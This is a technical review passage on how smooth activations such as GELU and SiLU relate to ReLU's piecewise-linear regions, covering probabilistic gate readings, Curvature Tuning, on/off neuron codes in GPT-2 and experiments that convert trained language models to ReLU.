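In the mixture, the noise determines how steep the gate is. If the noise has variance v and the prior odds change to keep the boundary in place, the log odds become a/v. Tighter clusters therefore give a steeper gate, and ReLU is the limit as v goes to zero.

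In Ramachandran and colleagues' network, the distribution of learned steepness values peaked near 1, which corresponds to a β near ½ on this scale. This is well below the value for ReLU, although larger weights can make up for a low steepness.

### Four regions at once

The two-neuron example has four linear regions, one for each on/off pattern. We can get a soft region assignment by treating the two gates as independent probabilities and multiplying them. With SiLU, the weight of "on, on" is 0.881 × 0.818 ≈ 0.72. The GELU column is calculated the same way, with gates of Φ(2) = 0.977 and Φ(1.5) = 0.933.

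| Pattern (a1, a2) | Affine map | Its value at (2, 0.5) | SiLU weight | GELU weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | −x1 − 2x2 + 2 | −1 | 0.720 | 0.912 |
| on, off | x1 | 2 | 0.161 | 0.065 |
| off, on | −2x1 − 2x2 + 2 | −3 | 0.097 | 0.021 |
| off, off | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

With the SiLU weights, the mean of the four values is −0.720 + 0.321 − 0.292 + 0 ≈ −0.691, which is exactly the SiLU network's output. The GELU weights give −0.845, which is exactly the GELU network's output. The mean always equals the output for a single layer, because the output is a sum over neurons and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

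Averaging the maps themselves with the SiLU weights gives −0.754x1 − 1.635x2 + 1.635, which is the frozen map at this input. Soft region assignment is therefore another way to describe the frozen map, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

### GELU as the average of a random gate

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave GELU a probabilistic reading two years before *From Hard to Soft*, without any clusters. Multiply the pre-activation a by a random number m that is 1 with probability Φ(a) and 0 otherwise. The neuron then passes its input through unchanged or drops it, and it drops low inputs more often. The mean output is

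Φ(a)·a + (1 − Φ(a))·0 = a·Φ(a)

GELU uses the normal distribution because neuron inputs tend to follow one, especially with batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's inputs across a batch of examples. If the inputs are standard normal, Φ(a) is the share of inputs that fall below a, so GELU scales each input by its rank among the neuron's usual inputs, while ReLU multiplies it by 0 or 1 depending on its sign. "Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)" also describes a version that uses a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and spread. With a mean of zero, this version becomes ReLU as the spread shrinks to zero.

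Networks can learn with random gates as their only nonlinearity. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained competitive networks this way on MNIST and on TIMIT, a speech dataset. A GELU language model instead computes the mean gated value in each layer and passes it on, which gives different results from drawing random gates throughout the network and averaging the outputs.

The difference can be large. Suppose the output of the SiLU example feeds into one more SiLU neuron, with weight 1 and no bias. In the actual network, the new neuron receives −0.691 and outputs −0.231. If random gates picked one of the four patterns instead, the new neuron would receive −1, 2, −3 or 0, and its mean output would be +0.076. The exact match between the weighted mean and the network's output therefore holds one layer at a time.

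### The shape of the gate

SiLU's gate also has a random version, which uses the logistic distribution instead of the normal. The logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so SiLU's gate is wider than GELU's, and it also has heavier tails. Most of the difference is in the width. Hendrycks and Gimpel's approximation a·σ(1.702a) narrows the logistic gate to match GELU's, which leaves a maximum error of about 0.02, near |a| = 2.3. GELU differs from ReLU by up to 0.17, about eight times as much.

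The optimization produces exact GELU if we replace the entropy penalty H(t) with n(z), where n is the standard normal density and z is the number for which Φ(z) = t. The derivative of n(z) with respect to t is −z, so with equal weights on the two terms (β = ½) the best choice has z = a, which means t = Φ(a). Balestriero and Baraniuk suggest trying penalties other than entropy but don't derive GELU this way. The mixture doesn't produce exact GELU, because two Gaussian clusters with equal spread always give a logistic gate.

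At this choice, t·a plus the penalty equals aΦ(a) + n(a), the mean of max(0, a + Z) when Z is standard normal noise. This mean is known in operations research as the first-order loss function, and *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) uses it to interpret GELU.

Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, tested how much the shape matters in trained models. They write an activation as a blend of affine branches with sigmoid gates. For SiLU, this is the same formula as the soft choice above, though they reach it without a mixture model. They replaced the activations in pretrained models with this form and kept all the weights fixed. This leaves SiLU models unchanged because the formula is identical, but it changes GELU models because a sigmoid gate only approximates Φ.

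In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, replacing GELU with a·σ(1.702a) raised perplexity by 0.2% on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles (from 29.249 to 29.314), and by 0.8% on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages (from 21.037 to 21.215). The researchers also rewrote the softmax in attention, but that step is an algebraic identity, so they attribute the whole change to replacing GELU.

The image classifier ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, was more sensitive, losing 1.09 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. Fitting the gate's steepness separately in each layer reduced the loss to 0.40 points, and a version with three branches eliminated the loss on a subset of 5,000 images. Sabih and colleagues give the error of the simple replacement as under 0.3% per element. That can't be a maximum, because the error is about 1% of the output at a = 2.

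For GPT-2, then, it hardly matters whether the gate is Gaussian or logistic, as long as its width is right, so SiLU's exact derivation is a reasonable approximation for GELU. This isn't evidence that either gate measures a probability, because the test would give the same result if the gates had no probabilistic meaning.

### What the probabilities refer to

In a trained network, the on/off pattern for a given input is known, because the pre-activations and their signs are known. The gates are probabilities only within the mixture, where they describe which cluster an input came from. The mixture comes from the network's weights rather than from a fit to the data, so the inputs may not form such clusters.

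The neurons of one layer also imply incompatible mixtures. In the example, the first neuron's mixture puts the inputs around (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the second neuron's mixture puts them around (0, 0) and (1, 1), although both neurons receive the same inputs. Balestriero and Baraniuk acknowledge that their first model generates a separate input for every neuron.

They therefore propose a joint model, in which the "on" neurons add their centres together before the noise comes in. For two neurons, this makes the log weight of "on, on", compared with "off, off", equal to

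a1 + a2 − w1·w2

The last term comes from the overlap between the two centres. If the weight vectors are orthogonal, it is zero and the gates can be multiplied, as Balestriero and Baraniuk prove for whole layers. In the example, w1·w2 = 1, and the joint model gives the four patterns weights of 0.49, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.04, in the order of the table. Their weighted mean is −0.43, but the SiLU network outputs −0.69, so its output is not an average over this model's probabilities.

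A standard transformer MLP cannot meet the condition because it has more neurons than inputs. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons with 768 inputs each, but a 768-dimensional space can contain at most 768 nonzero vectors at right angles to each other. Balestriero and Baraniuk found that penalizing non-orthogonal weights when training a convolutional network raised accuracy from 80.3% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.6% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100, at one of the three learning rates they tried. This is a good reason to try orthogonal weights, but it doesn't apply to models trained without them.

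Multiplying the gates also gives weight to patterns that no input produces, such as the eighth pattern when three lines cut a plane into seven regions. A layer of GPT-2 Small's size has 2^3072 possible patterns, a number with 925 digits, while the number of regions has at most about 750 digits, so nearly all the patterns in the weighted sum match no region. The sum still gives the right output because every pattern has an affine map, even if no input produces the pattern. However, "probabilities over patterns" would be a more accurate name than "probabilities over regions".

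The weights are also spread over a very large number of patterns. If the pre-activations of 3,072 GELU neurons are standard normal, the gates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and even the most probable pattern typically has a weight of about 10^−410. With a standard deviation of 5, that weight is still only about 10^−100, but the activations are within 2% of ReLU's and the on/off pattern describes the layer well. This is because the uncertain neurons have pre-activations near zero and contribute little to the output. The weight of a whole pattern is therefore a bad measure of how ReLU-like a layer is, and the individual gates, together with the sizes of the pre-activations, are much more informative.

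### The polytope lens with soft codes

Black and colleagues discuss smooth activations in an appendix. They write that a network with GELU or Swish needs a probabilistic spline code instead of a binary one. Each neuron contributes a number between 0 and 1 rather than a bit, and the affine map at an input is the average of all the regions' maps, weighted by each region's probability. They regard this as a relaxation to "soft" polytopes and say that their arguments still apply.

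Part of the polytope lens still applies to smooth activations. Inputs with similar gates have similar frozen maps, so one can cluster the codes and look for a common theme in each cluster. For a single layer, the soft description also gives the exact output at each input, as the ReLU description does.

In a ReLU network, an input can move some distance before its code changes. With soft codes, the weights change with every step, so the description no longer holds over a range of inputs. The weighted map is a frozen map, which leaves out this change, so it isn't the network's derivative. The tangent map includes the change, but it isn't a weighted average of the regions' maps.

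One of Black and colleagues' main arguments is that a direction should keep its meaning under scaling as long as the activation stays inside one polytope. For a smooth neuron, however, even slight scaling changes the map. Doubling both pre-activations in the example raises the SiLU gates from 0.881 and 0.818 to 0.982 and 0.953. As with the tangent map, the usable range of scaling depends on the chosen tolerance.

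The code also no longer identifies a single region. Every pattern has a nonzero weight at every input, so every input belongs to all regions to some degree, and there are no boundaries or separate regions to count. One has to round the gates to recover binary codes such as those Black and colleagues clustered in GPT-2 Small. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) similarly reasons about a partition into polytopes, although it acknowledges, citing Balestriero and Baraniuk, that the regions in a language model's MLP are probabilistic. The signs of the pre-activations do define such a partition, but any result that needs one affine map per polytope is only approximate for a smooth activation, with an error that depends on how many neurons have pre-activations near zero.

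### Curvature Tuning

*Curvature Tuning* (Hu and Balestriero, 2025) put the theory to practical use by introducing a method that softens the activations of a trained ReLU network with a single number, β. The method replaces every ReLU with a smooth function controlled by β, leaves all the weights unchanged, and keeps the value of β that works best. The version presented at NeurIPS that year (Hu, Gamba and Balestriero, 2025) has newer experiments.

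There are two natural ways to smooth a ReLU, and the method uses both. One is to soften the choice between the two affine functions, which gives Swish. The other is to soften the maximum itself, which gives softplus, log(1 + e^a) in its basic form. The entropy objective connects them. At β = ½, doubling the best value of the objective gives

log(1 + e^a) = a·σ(a) + H(σ(a))

so softplus is SiLU plus the entropy of the gate. That entropy is always positive and is more than enough to lift the curve from below ReLU to above it. At a = 0, for example, SiLU gives 0 and softplus gives 0.69.

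Either function alone would shift the average output of every neuron, downwards with Swish and upwards with softplus. In a deep network the shifts add up, and without retraining the later layers cannot correct for them. Hu and Balestriero therefore average the two:

f(a) = ½·a·σ(βa/(1 − β)) + ½·(1 − β)·log(1 + e^(a/(1 − β)))

This reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. At equal steepness, softplus and Swish each differ from ReLU by an area of π²/6 divided by the square of the steepness, and the two areas would cancel over the whole line. But the formula makes softplus slightly steeper than Swish, so Swish's area is 1/β² times as large, or 23% larger at β = 0.9.

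The first version of the paper also states that the network becomes affine at β = 0. That is true of the Swish half, but the softplus half is then log(1 + e^a), which is still curved. The error does not affect the later experiments with one shared β, because they search only values of β between 0.7 and 1.

The gains from a single β are modest. The NeurIPS version kept the weights of ImageNet classifiers fixed, trained a new output layer for each of 12 other datasets, and chose β on validation data. Average accuracy rose from 73.96% to 75.34% with ResNet-18 and from 76.24% to 76.92% with the deeper ResNet-50, but barely changed with ResNet-152. The best values of β averaged 0.84, 0.94 and 0.96 for the three networks. These correspond to Swish gates 5 to 24 times as steep as SiLU's, so the networks did best when they stayed close to ReLU.

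A second variant learns separate values of β and separate mixes of the two curves across the network. It reached 78.26% with ResNet-18, compared with 73.64% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. It used about a ninth as many trainable parameters as LoRA. On most datasets, the learned values of β clustered near 0 and near 1, with few in between. Training seems to have made some units much softer and left others almost as hard as ReLU, a difference that an average β would not show.

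The largest gains were against adversarial attacks, which add small, deliberately harmful changes to an image. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 0.3% to 9.3%. But for these results, the paper reports accuracy at the β that scored best on each benchmark, and the search includes β = 1, which is the original network, so the method could not score below the original. For ordinary image corruptions, such as noise and blur, accuracy barely changed.

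The theory guarantees that changing β turns a piecewise linear network into a smooth one in a controlled way if the layers are built from affine steps and convex piecewise linear functions. Transformer MLPs meet this condition if they use ReLU, but attention does not. Most transformers also have no ReLU to smooth, so the experiments used versions of two image transformers, Swin-T and Swin-S, with ReLU in place of GELU. These were trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 training images.

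A shared β then raised average accuracy on the 12 datasets from 41.64% to 42.16% in Swin-T and from 40.52% to 40.56% in Swin-S. The learned version reached 45.11% and 44.94%, while LoRA reached 49.75% and 50.48% with more than a hundred times as many trainable parameters. The paper offers the small parameter count and small training set as explanations for the gap. Its experiments include no language models.

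## On and off patterns of GELU neurons in GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, rounded the neurons of GPT-2 Small to on or off to find out what the resulting code preserves. He concluded that the MLPs make binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing, while the signals stay continuous. The bits carry information about what the MLP does with a token, but this doesn't establish that tokens with the same bits share an affine map, and some of Balogh's own results suggest that they don't.

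### Sorting the neurons and the tokens

Balogh ran about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText-103 through the model and recorded every MLP's inputs and outputs. A neuron counts as on when its GELU output is above 0.1, which requires a pre-activation above about 0.18.

To sort the tokens, he fitted one affine map per layer that predicts the MLP's output from its input. The part of the output that this map misses is

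δ = MLP(x) − (Wx + b)

and the length of δ measures how far the MLP departs from linear behaviour on that token. The quarter of tokens with the shortest δ are "linear" and the 5% with the longest are "highly nonlinear". These labels compare the MLP with a single map for all text. A ReLU network would also have tokens with a long δ, wherever the affine map of a region differs from the overall fit.

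### Seven neurons and an exception

The clearest pattern is in layer 11, the last of the model's 12 layers (the numbering starts at 0). Seven neurons there are on for 75% to 99% of the linear tokens but for only 16% to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Neuron N2123 does the opposite, with 0.4% and 80.7%. Balogh calls the seven neurons a consensus and N2123 an exception handler. He grouped the tokens by how many of the seven are on, then removed the whole layer 11 MLP for one group at a time and measured how well the model predicted the next token:

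| Usual neurons on | Share of tokens | N2123 on | Average length of MLP output | Perplexity with MLP | Perplexity without MLP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% |
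| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% |

The MLP matters more when the seven neurons are off. But removing the MLP also removes its linear part, so the last column doesn't show that the nonlinearity matters more. Setting N2123's output to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every group, so Balogh treats N2123 as an indicator of a decision that depends on many neurons, rather than as the switch itself.

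He also reports that N2123 is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven, and describes this as a hard if/else rule. Exclusivity here is the percentage of tokens with only one of the two neurons on, among tokens with at least one on. It is high for any pair in which one neuron is rarely on. N2123 is on for 11.3% of tokens and N2, one of the seven, for 78.3%, so the pair would score 89% even if they were unrelated. Balogh measured 95.7%. When N2123 is on, N2 is still on about a third of the time. That is far below its usual 78%, so the two tend not to be on together, but they don't follow an if/else rule.

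### Eight bits against eight numbers

The comparison most relevant to linear regions uses a different set of eight neurons in layer 11, only one of which is among the seven. Balogh chose them because their firing rates best separate mildly nonlinear tokens from linear ones. Their bits have some grammatical meaning. For example, the pattern with only N2821 on is 41 times as common among the mildly nonlinear tokens, and it occurs mostly on words such as "a", "the" and "is". He then made one prediction from the neurons' actual outputs and another from their bits alone.

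The first test was to predict whether a token's δ is among the longest quarter, which Balogh calls the routing decision. Predictions from the bits were right for 79.2% of tokens and predictions from the actual outputs for 78.8%, so rounding did not reduce accuracy. However, always answering "no" would be right for about 75% of tokens. The eight neurons improve on that by only about four points, so there was little information to lose by rounding.

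The second prediction was the length of the MLP's output. R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.36 with the neurons' actual outputs and 0.22 with the bits, so rounding reduced it by about two-fifths.

Neither result shows whether GELU neurons still divide the input space into approximately linear regions. Even in a ReLU network, the output varies with the input inside a region, so the bits would predict the output's size imperfectly there too. A direct test, which Balogh didn't run, would collect tokens with the same code and check whether one affine map fits them all. This would be difficult with all 3,072 bits, because probably very few tokens share a full code, but it could work with the codes of a few important neurons.

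### Many "on" neurons are on the curved part of GELU

Balogh at one point calls GELU neurons piecewise linear, which they are not. Elsewhere he makes the weaker claim that trained neurons are mostly close to zero or close to the identity, and that the network uses the flat parts of the curve and not the transition between them. His check on the 0.1 threshold gives a way to test this:

| Output threshold | Pre-activation needed | N2123 on | The seven usual neurons on, average |
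|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 13.1% | 79.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 12.2% | 77.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| 1.0 | 1.14 | 6.2% | 23.4% |

At every threshold, N2123 is on less often as more of the seven are on, which is what Balogh wanted to check. But the last column falls from 74.5% at a threshold of 0.1 to 23.4% at 1.0. So in about two-thirds of the cases that count as on at 0.1, a usual neuron's pre-activation is only between 0.18 and 1.14. In that range, GELU's output is 13% to 43% below ReLU's, and its slope rises from 0.64 to 1.11.

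Two tokens can therefore have the same bit for a neuron even though its slope, and so its contribution to the tangent map, differs between them by a factor of 1.7. A bit of 0 is no more precise, since it covers slopes from −0.13 to 0.64. For these seven neurons, tokens with the same code don't necessarily have even roughly the same affine map. These are only seven of the layer's 3,072 neurons, and the rest may be closer to ReLU.

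### Comparisons with random neurons and random weights

To see whether the pattern could arise by chance, Balogh ran 1,000 trials with random neurons from the same layer. Each trial used seven neurons that are on for more than half of the tokens and one that is on for 1% to 10%. Average exclusivity was higher than the real 95.8% in 220 trials, so that number is not unusual by this test. The gradient is much more unusual. N2123's firing rate changes by about 94 percentage points between the first and last rows of the table of eight groups, while the largest change in any random set was 53.5 points. Only ten random sets had a larger ratio between the longest and shortest average outputs than the real neurons did.

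The comparison is still biased towards the real neurons, because Balogh picked them for having the largest shifts in firing rate between linear and highly nonlinear tokens. A fairer control would repeat the same search in a network where no such structure should exist. He did test an untrained GPT-2 with random weights and found no gradient, but the figures he gives are for neuron 2123, which is an arbitrary choice in an untrained network.

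### The failure of polynomials

Balogh tested whether polynomials could capture the MLP's nonlinearity without any on/off code, as they might if it were smooth and simple. He compressed the MLP's input to its 50 main directions of variation and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to predict δ for the 10% of tokens where δ was longest. On held-out tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Clustering the layer 9 tokens first, by five methods, didn't help, and the best cluster reached 2.1%. The polynomials succeeded only on paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic explained 45% of the variance.

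This is weak evidence for the discrete switching that Balogh infers from it. A GELU MLP is always smooth, but most smooth functions are not low-degree polynomials, so polynomial fits could fail in the same way on a GELU layer with almost no ReLU-like neurons. The fits also had only about 7,000 tokens of data, while a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients for each output and a polynomial of degree 7 has about 264 million. A cubic in 10 directions needs only 286 coefficients and did no better, but ten directions leave out much of the neurons' input.

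### Another explanation for N2123

A month later, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) extended the account of layer 11 to cover 27 named neurons, 20 of which form the exception handler. The two papers are hard to reconcile. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, N2123 is on mainly for function words such as "a" and "the", while in *Darkness Visible* it responds to fragments of words. The low perplexity of 5.4 in the top row of the first table fits the second description better, since the rest of a word is usually easier to guess than the word after "the".

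The firing rates also differ. *Darkness Visible* also counts a neuron as firing when its output is below −0.1, which happens for pre-activations between about −1.5 and −0.25. By that rule, N2123 fires on 70.9% of tokens instead of 11.3%. The definition therefore determines whether the neuron is usually on or off, which makes a binary description awkward. The earlier paper finds versions of the consensus pattern in layer 0 and in several layers from 7 to 11, while the later one, which looks for rare neurons that fire together, finds nothing comparable before the last layer.

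An earlier paper, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), points to a different role for N2123. It lists N2123 among six "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but they write in directions that barely affect the scores of individual tokens. They lengthen the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number, all the scores shrink, and the prediction becomes less confident. At least four of the six (N584, N2123, N2378 and N2910) are in Balogh's exception handler.

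This could explain why the MLP's output is nearly three times as long when the seven usual neurons are off. It also fits the odd finding in *Darkness Visible* that removing five neurons, including N2123 and N2910, raises perplexity by only 0.2%, even though they supply 54% of the output's length on exception tokens. The match isn't perfect, because Stolfo and colleagues found that N2378 had the strongest effect on confidence and N2123 had only a slight one.

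Balogh suggests that a model could skip the MLP when all seven neurons are on. For those tokens, the MLP multiplies the probability of the correct next token by 0.85 on average, and he calls its contribution noise. But in his table, removing it raises perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true because perplexity uses the logarithm of the probability, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An MLP that makes predictions more cautious can lower the average probability of the correct token and still improve perplexity. Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off in N2378, which slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents large losses on confident errors.

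Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in several larger models, up to LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports substantial changes in loss after fixing the top three entropy neurons at their average values in GPT-2 Small and Medium.

### Larger and gated models

Balogh reports that the consensus pattern does not replicate cleanly in GPT-2 Medium and Large, and suggests that a small MLP may switch sharply only because it lacks the capacity for anything smoother. His test can't show whether this is right because, as his appendix acknowledges, it uses neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small, which are unrelated neurons in the larger models. He also looked at layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium, in the middle of that model's 24 layers.

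A companion paper, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), has better evidence on GPT-2 Medium. It measures how much the loss on each token rises when a linear fit replaces an MLP, which is a more direct measure of whether the token needs the nonlinearity. Given the MLP's inputs for one token whose loss rose and one whose loss didn't, a simple classifier would rank them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Whether a token was a function word made almost no difference. If GPT-2 Medium makes a binary routing decision, it isn't easy to detect from the MLP's input.

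The broadest test of on/off patterns in smooth networks comes from image classifiers. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative, in networks with ReLU, GELU, SiLU or tanh (an S-shaped activation function). They classified each image by finding the training images with the most similar signs in the last hidden layer and taking their most common class. In wide and deep enough networks, this matched the full network's accuracy. They then replaced the size of every neuron's output with a random number but kept its sign. ResNet-18 still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but plain feed-forward networks lost accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by about 34 percentage points with GELU and about 36 with ReLU.

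Flipping a fifth of the signs while keeping the magnitudes reduced every network's accuracy to roughly chance. That result probably overstates the importance of signs for GELU. Its output never falls below −0.17, so flipping an output of 3 to −3 creates a value that could never occur in normal use. The signs also identify only the class of an image, which is much less specific than identifying an affine map. Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work.

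Knowing which neurons are most active is also useful in gated language models, but their values still matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. For each token, they kept the actual values of the most active neurons in an MLP, typically about 50, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the result initially matched the MLP's output less well than a constant would. After they trained a linear correction, this method preserved the model's original predictions better than transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP. The transcoders still reproduced the MLP's output more accurately.

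Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a strongly active gated neuron is approximately a product of two linear functions, so even knowing exactly which neurons are active would not give an affine map. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) found that trained SwiGLU models are sensitive to capping or weakening large positive gate values, even though a capped gate is still on.

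## Swapping GELU and SiLU for ReLU in trained language models

Balogh's on/off codes leave the model unchanged. A more drastic test replaces the activation function in every MLP of a trained model with ReLU, which gives each neuron an exact kink at zero. The immediate drop in quality indicates how much the model relied on the smooth curve. Researchers then usually fine-tune the model and measure how much of the lost quality it recovers.

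Most of this work aims to make models run faster. ReLU produces exact zeros, so a program can skip the weights that would multiply them. The papers therefore report sparsity, the share of activations that are exactly zero, which is not the same as piecewise linearity.

### Converting Falcon and Llama

*MoEfication* (2021) converted BERT-Large from GELU to ReLU. After 400 further training steps, the loss was close to the original model's. Accuracy on MNLI, a sentence-comparison task, fell from 85.2% to 84.8%.

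Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, did the same with much larger models. Falcon 7B has plain MLPs with GELU, and Llama 7B has gated MLPs with SiLU on the gate branch. In the first stage, they replaced these activations with ReLU. In the second, they also inserted a ReLU after each normalization layer, so that the inputs to attention and to the MLP contain zeros too. The table gives the results after fine-tuning, with accuracy averaged over nine tasks:

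| Model | Zeros among the MLP's hidden activations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 66.4% |

The fine-tuning used 30 billion tokens of web text for stage 1 and 50 billion for stage 2, or 3% to 5% of Llama's original training. The unconverted models did not get this extra training, so some of the remaining gap may come from the fine-tuning data rather than from ReLU, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge.

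### Where the pre-activations lie

Mirzadeh and colleagues also plotted the pre-activations before and after conversion. The distributions barely changed, so they could predict a converted model's sparsity from the original. *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, a December 2026 paper, reports figures consistent with this. In its converted Qwen3-1.7B, 77% of the gates were zero immediately after the swap, and the share stayed between 75% and 77% through a long period of further training.

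The Llama distribution also partly shows how large real pre-activations are. About 62% to 65% are negative, and Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 95% are below 1, so roughly 30% must lie between 0 and 1. That is about six-sevenths of the positive ones. In that range, SiLU's output is 27% to 50% below ReLU's, and its slope rises from 0.5 to 0.93. Most of Llama's "on" gates are therefore on the curved part of SiLU, much like the seven GPT-2 neurons Balogh singled out.

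As a rough illustration, a normal distribution that matches both percentages has a mean of about −0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. For this distribution, the root-mean-square gap between SiLU and ReLU would be about half of ReLU's root-mean-square output. The real distribution isn't normal, but a gap of this size would not be a small perturbation.

The distribution of pre-activations also depends on the activation used in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained four versions of OPT 1.3B, a model with plain MLPs, using SiLU, GELU, ReLU and a Swish with steepness 8. The distributions started out the same but gradually diverged, with steeper gates leading to more concentration around zero. A network with a wide gate seems to compensate partly by spreading its pre-activations further.

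### The damage before fine-tuning

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CATS*, measured the drop in two models with SiLU gates. They compared ReLU with a gentler change of their own, which sets a SiLU output to zero only if its magnitude is below a threshold. They chose each layer's threshold from 500 text samples so that a given share of the outputs fell below it. These are average accuracies on eight tasks, with no fine-tuning:

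| Model | Original | Smallest 50% set to zero | Smallest 70% | Smallest 90% | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 68.9% | 67.1% | 43.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.9% | 64.3% | 61.4% | 47.6% | 35.3% |

Random guessing would score about 34% on these tasks, so both models lost almost all of their ability with ReLU. Setting 70% of the gates to zero lowered scores by only 3 to 5 points.

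One reason for the difference is that SiLU's curve dips below zero for negative inputs. At 70% sparsity, the magnitude threshold is about 0.15. Pre-activations between about −2.9 and −0.37 give SiLU outputs below −0.15, which thresholding keeps but ReLU replaces with zero.

Removing SiLU's negative outputs is enough to break a trained model. In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) replaced SiLU in Qwen3-1.7B with R-S+, an activation that is zero for negative pre-activations and identical to SiLU for positive ones. The loss per token rose from 1.71 to 10.26. Guessing uniformly among Qwen3's roughly 150,000 tokens would give about 11.9. The model evidently depends on SiLU's small negative outputs, which never go below −0.28.

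By this measure, none of the three models is close to a ReLU network. But the test is harsh because it changes every layer at once. Each layer receives inputs that earlier layers have distorted, so moderate errors can build up into a collapse. Swapping one layer at a time would be a fairer measure of how ReLU-like each MLP is. All three models also use SiLU, which is further from ReLU than GELU is at most pre-activations.

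Training can make the drop much smaller. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained models in which a neuron with a negative pre-activation randomly output either SiLU's value or zero. When they switched a finished 1.5-billion-parameter model to ReLU, its loss rose from 2.14 to 2.31 if SiLU's share had been 30%, and to 2.53 if it had been 50%. The 30% model never had to rely fully on the negative values, and it kept most of its ability after the swap.

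### Recovery is weaker evidence

Fine-tuning quickly recovers most of the lost performance. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, the loss on text similar to the training data fell from 10.26 to 1.72 within 2.6 billion tokens. Lomeli and colleagues also trained an unconverted copy on the same data, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had not done. At the end of the full schedule, the converted model's loss was 1.665 and the copy's was 1.660. The conversion lowered the average score on 12 benchmarks by 0.4 percentage points, while the change of training data had lowered it by 2.5.

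Full recovery takes longer. In a series of smaller models, returning to the loss they had just before the swap took 15 to 25 training tokens per parameter, compared with 80 for the original training. An unconverted model would have kept improving during that additional training.

This recovery suggests that a ReLU network of similar quality lies fairly close by in weight space, since a short run of training can reach it. It doesn't show that the original model was nearly piecewise linear, because models also recover from much stranger replacements. In Llama, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried the shifted function ReLU(a − 1), which outputs zero for about 95% of pre-activations, and the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as with ordinary ReLU.

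The 2026 experiments have a similar result for squared ReLU. These are the final losses of a model with 0.81 billion parameters after conversion from SiLU and identical further training:

| Activation after the swap | Final loss | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU (no change) | 2.145 | none |
| Squared ReLU | 2.151 | 40% |
| R-S+ | 2.153 | 69% |
| ReLU | 2.159 | 76% |
| ReLU shifted by 1.2 | 2.160 | 79% |

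Squared ReLU recovers slightly better than ReLU, although nobody would conclude that the original SiLU neurons were secretly quadratic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the network's behaviour may not change, because its pre-activation distributions are stable. The histograms don't show which neurons are on for which tokens, so they can't be used to determine whether this is true. Any linear regions found in a converted model therefore describe that model, and a separate check is needed before applying them to the original.

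### Sparsity without piecewise linearity

Methods that set small activations to zero without retraining have continued to improve. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the thresholding rule from CATS but chooses each threshold by how much it distorts the MLP's output. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) select neurons by the product of the gate and value branches, using a low-precision estimate to avoid computing every product. Their method beat other training-free methods at every sparsity level in ten models from six families, and made text generation up to 1.99 times as fast at 70% sparsity.

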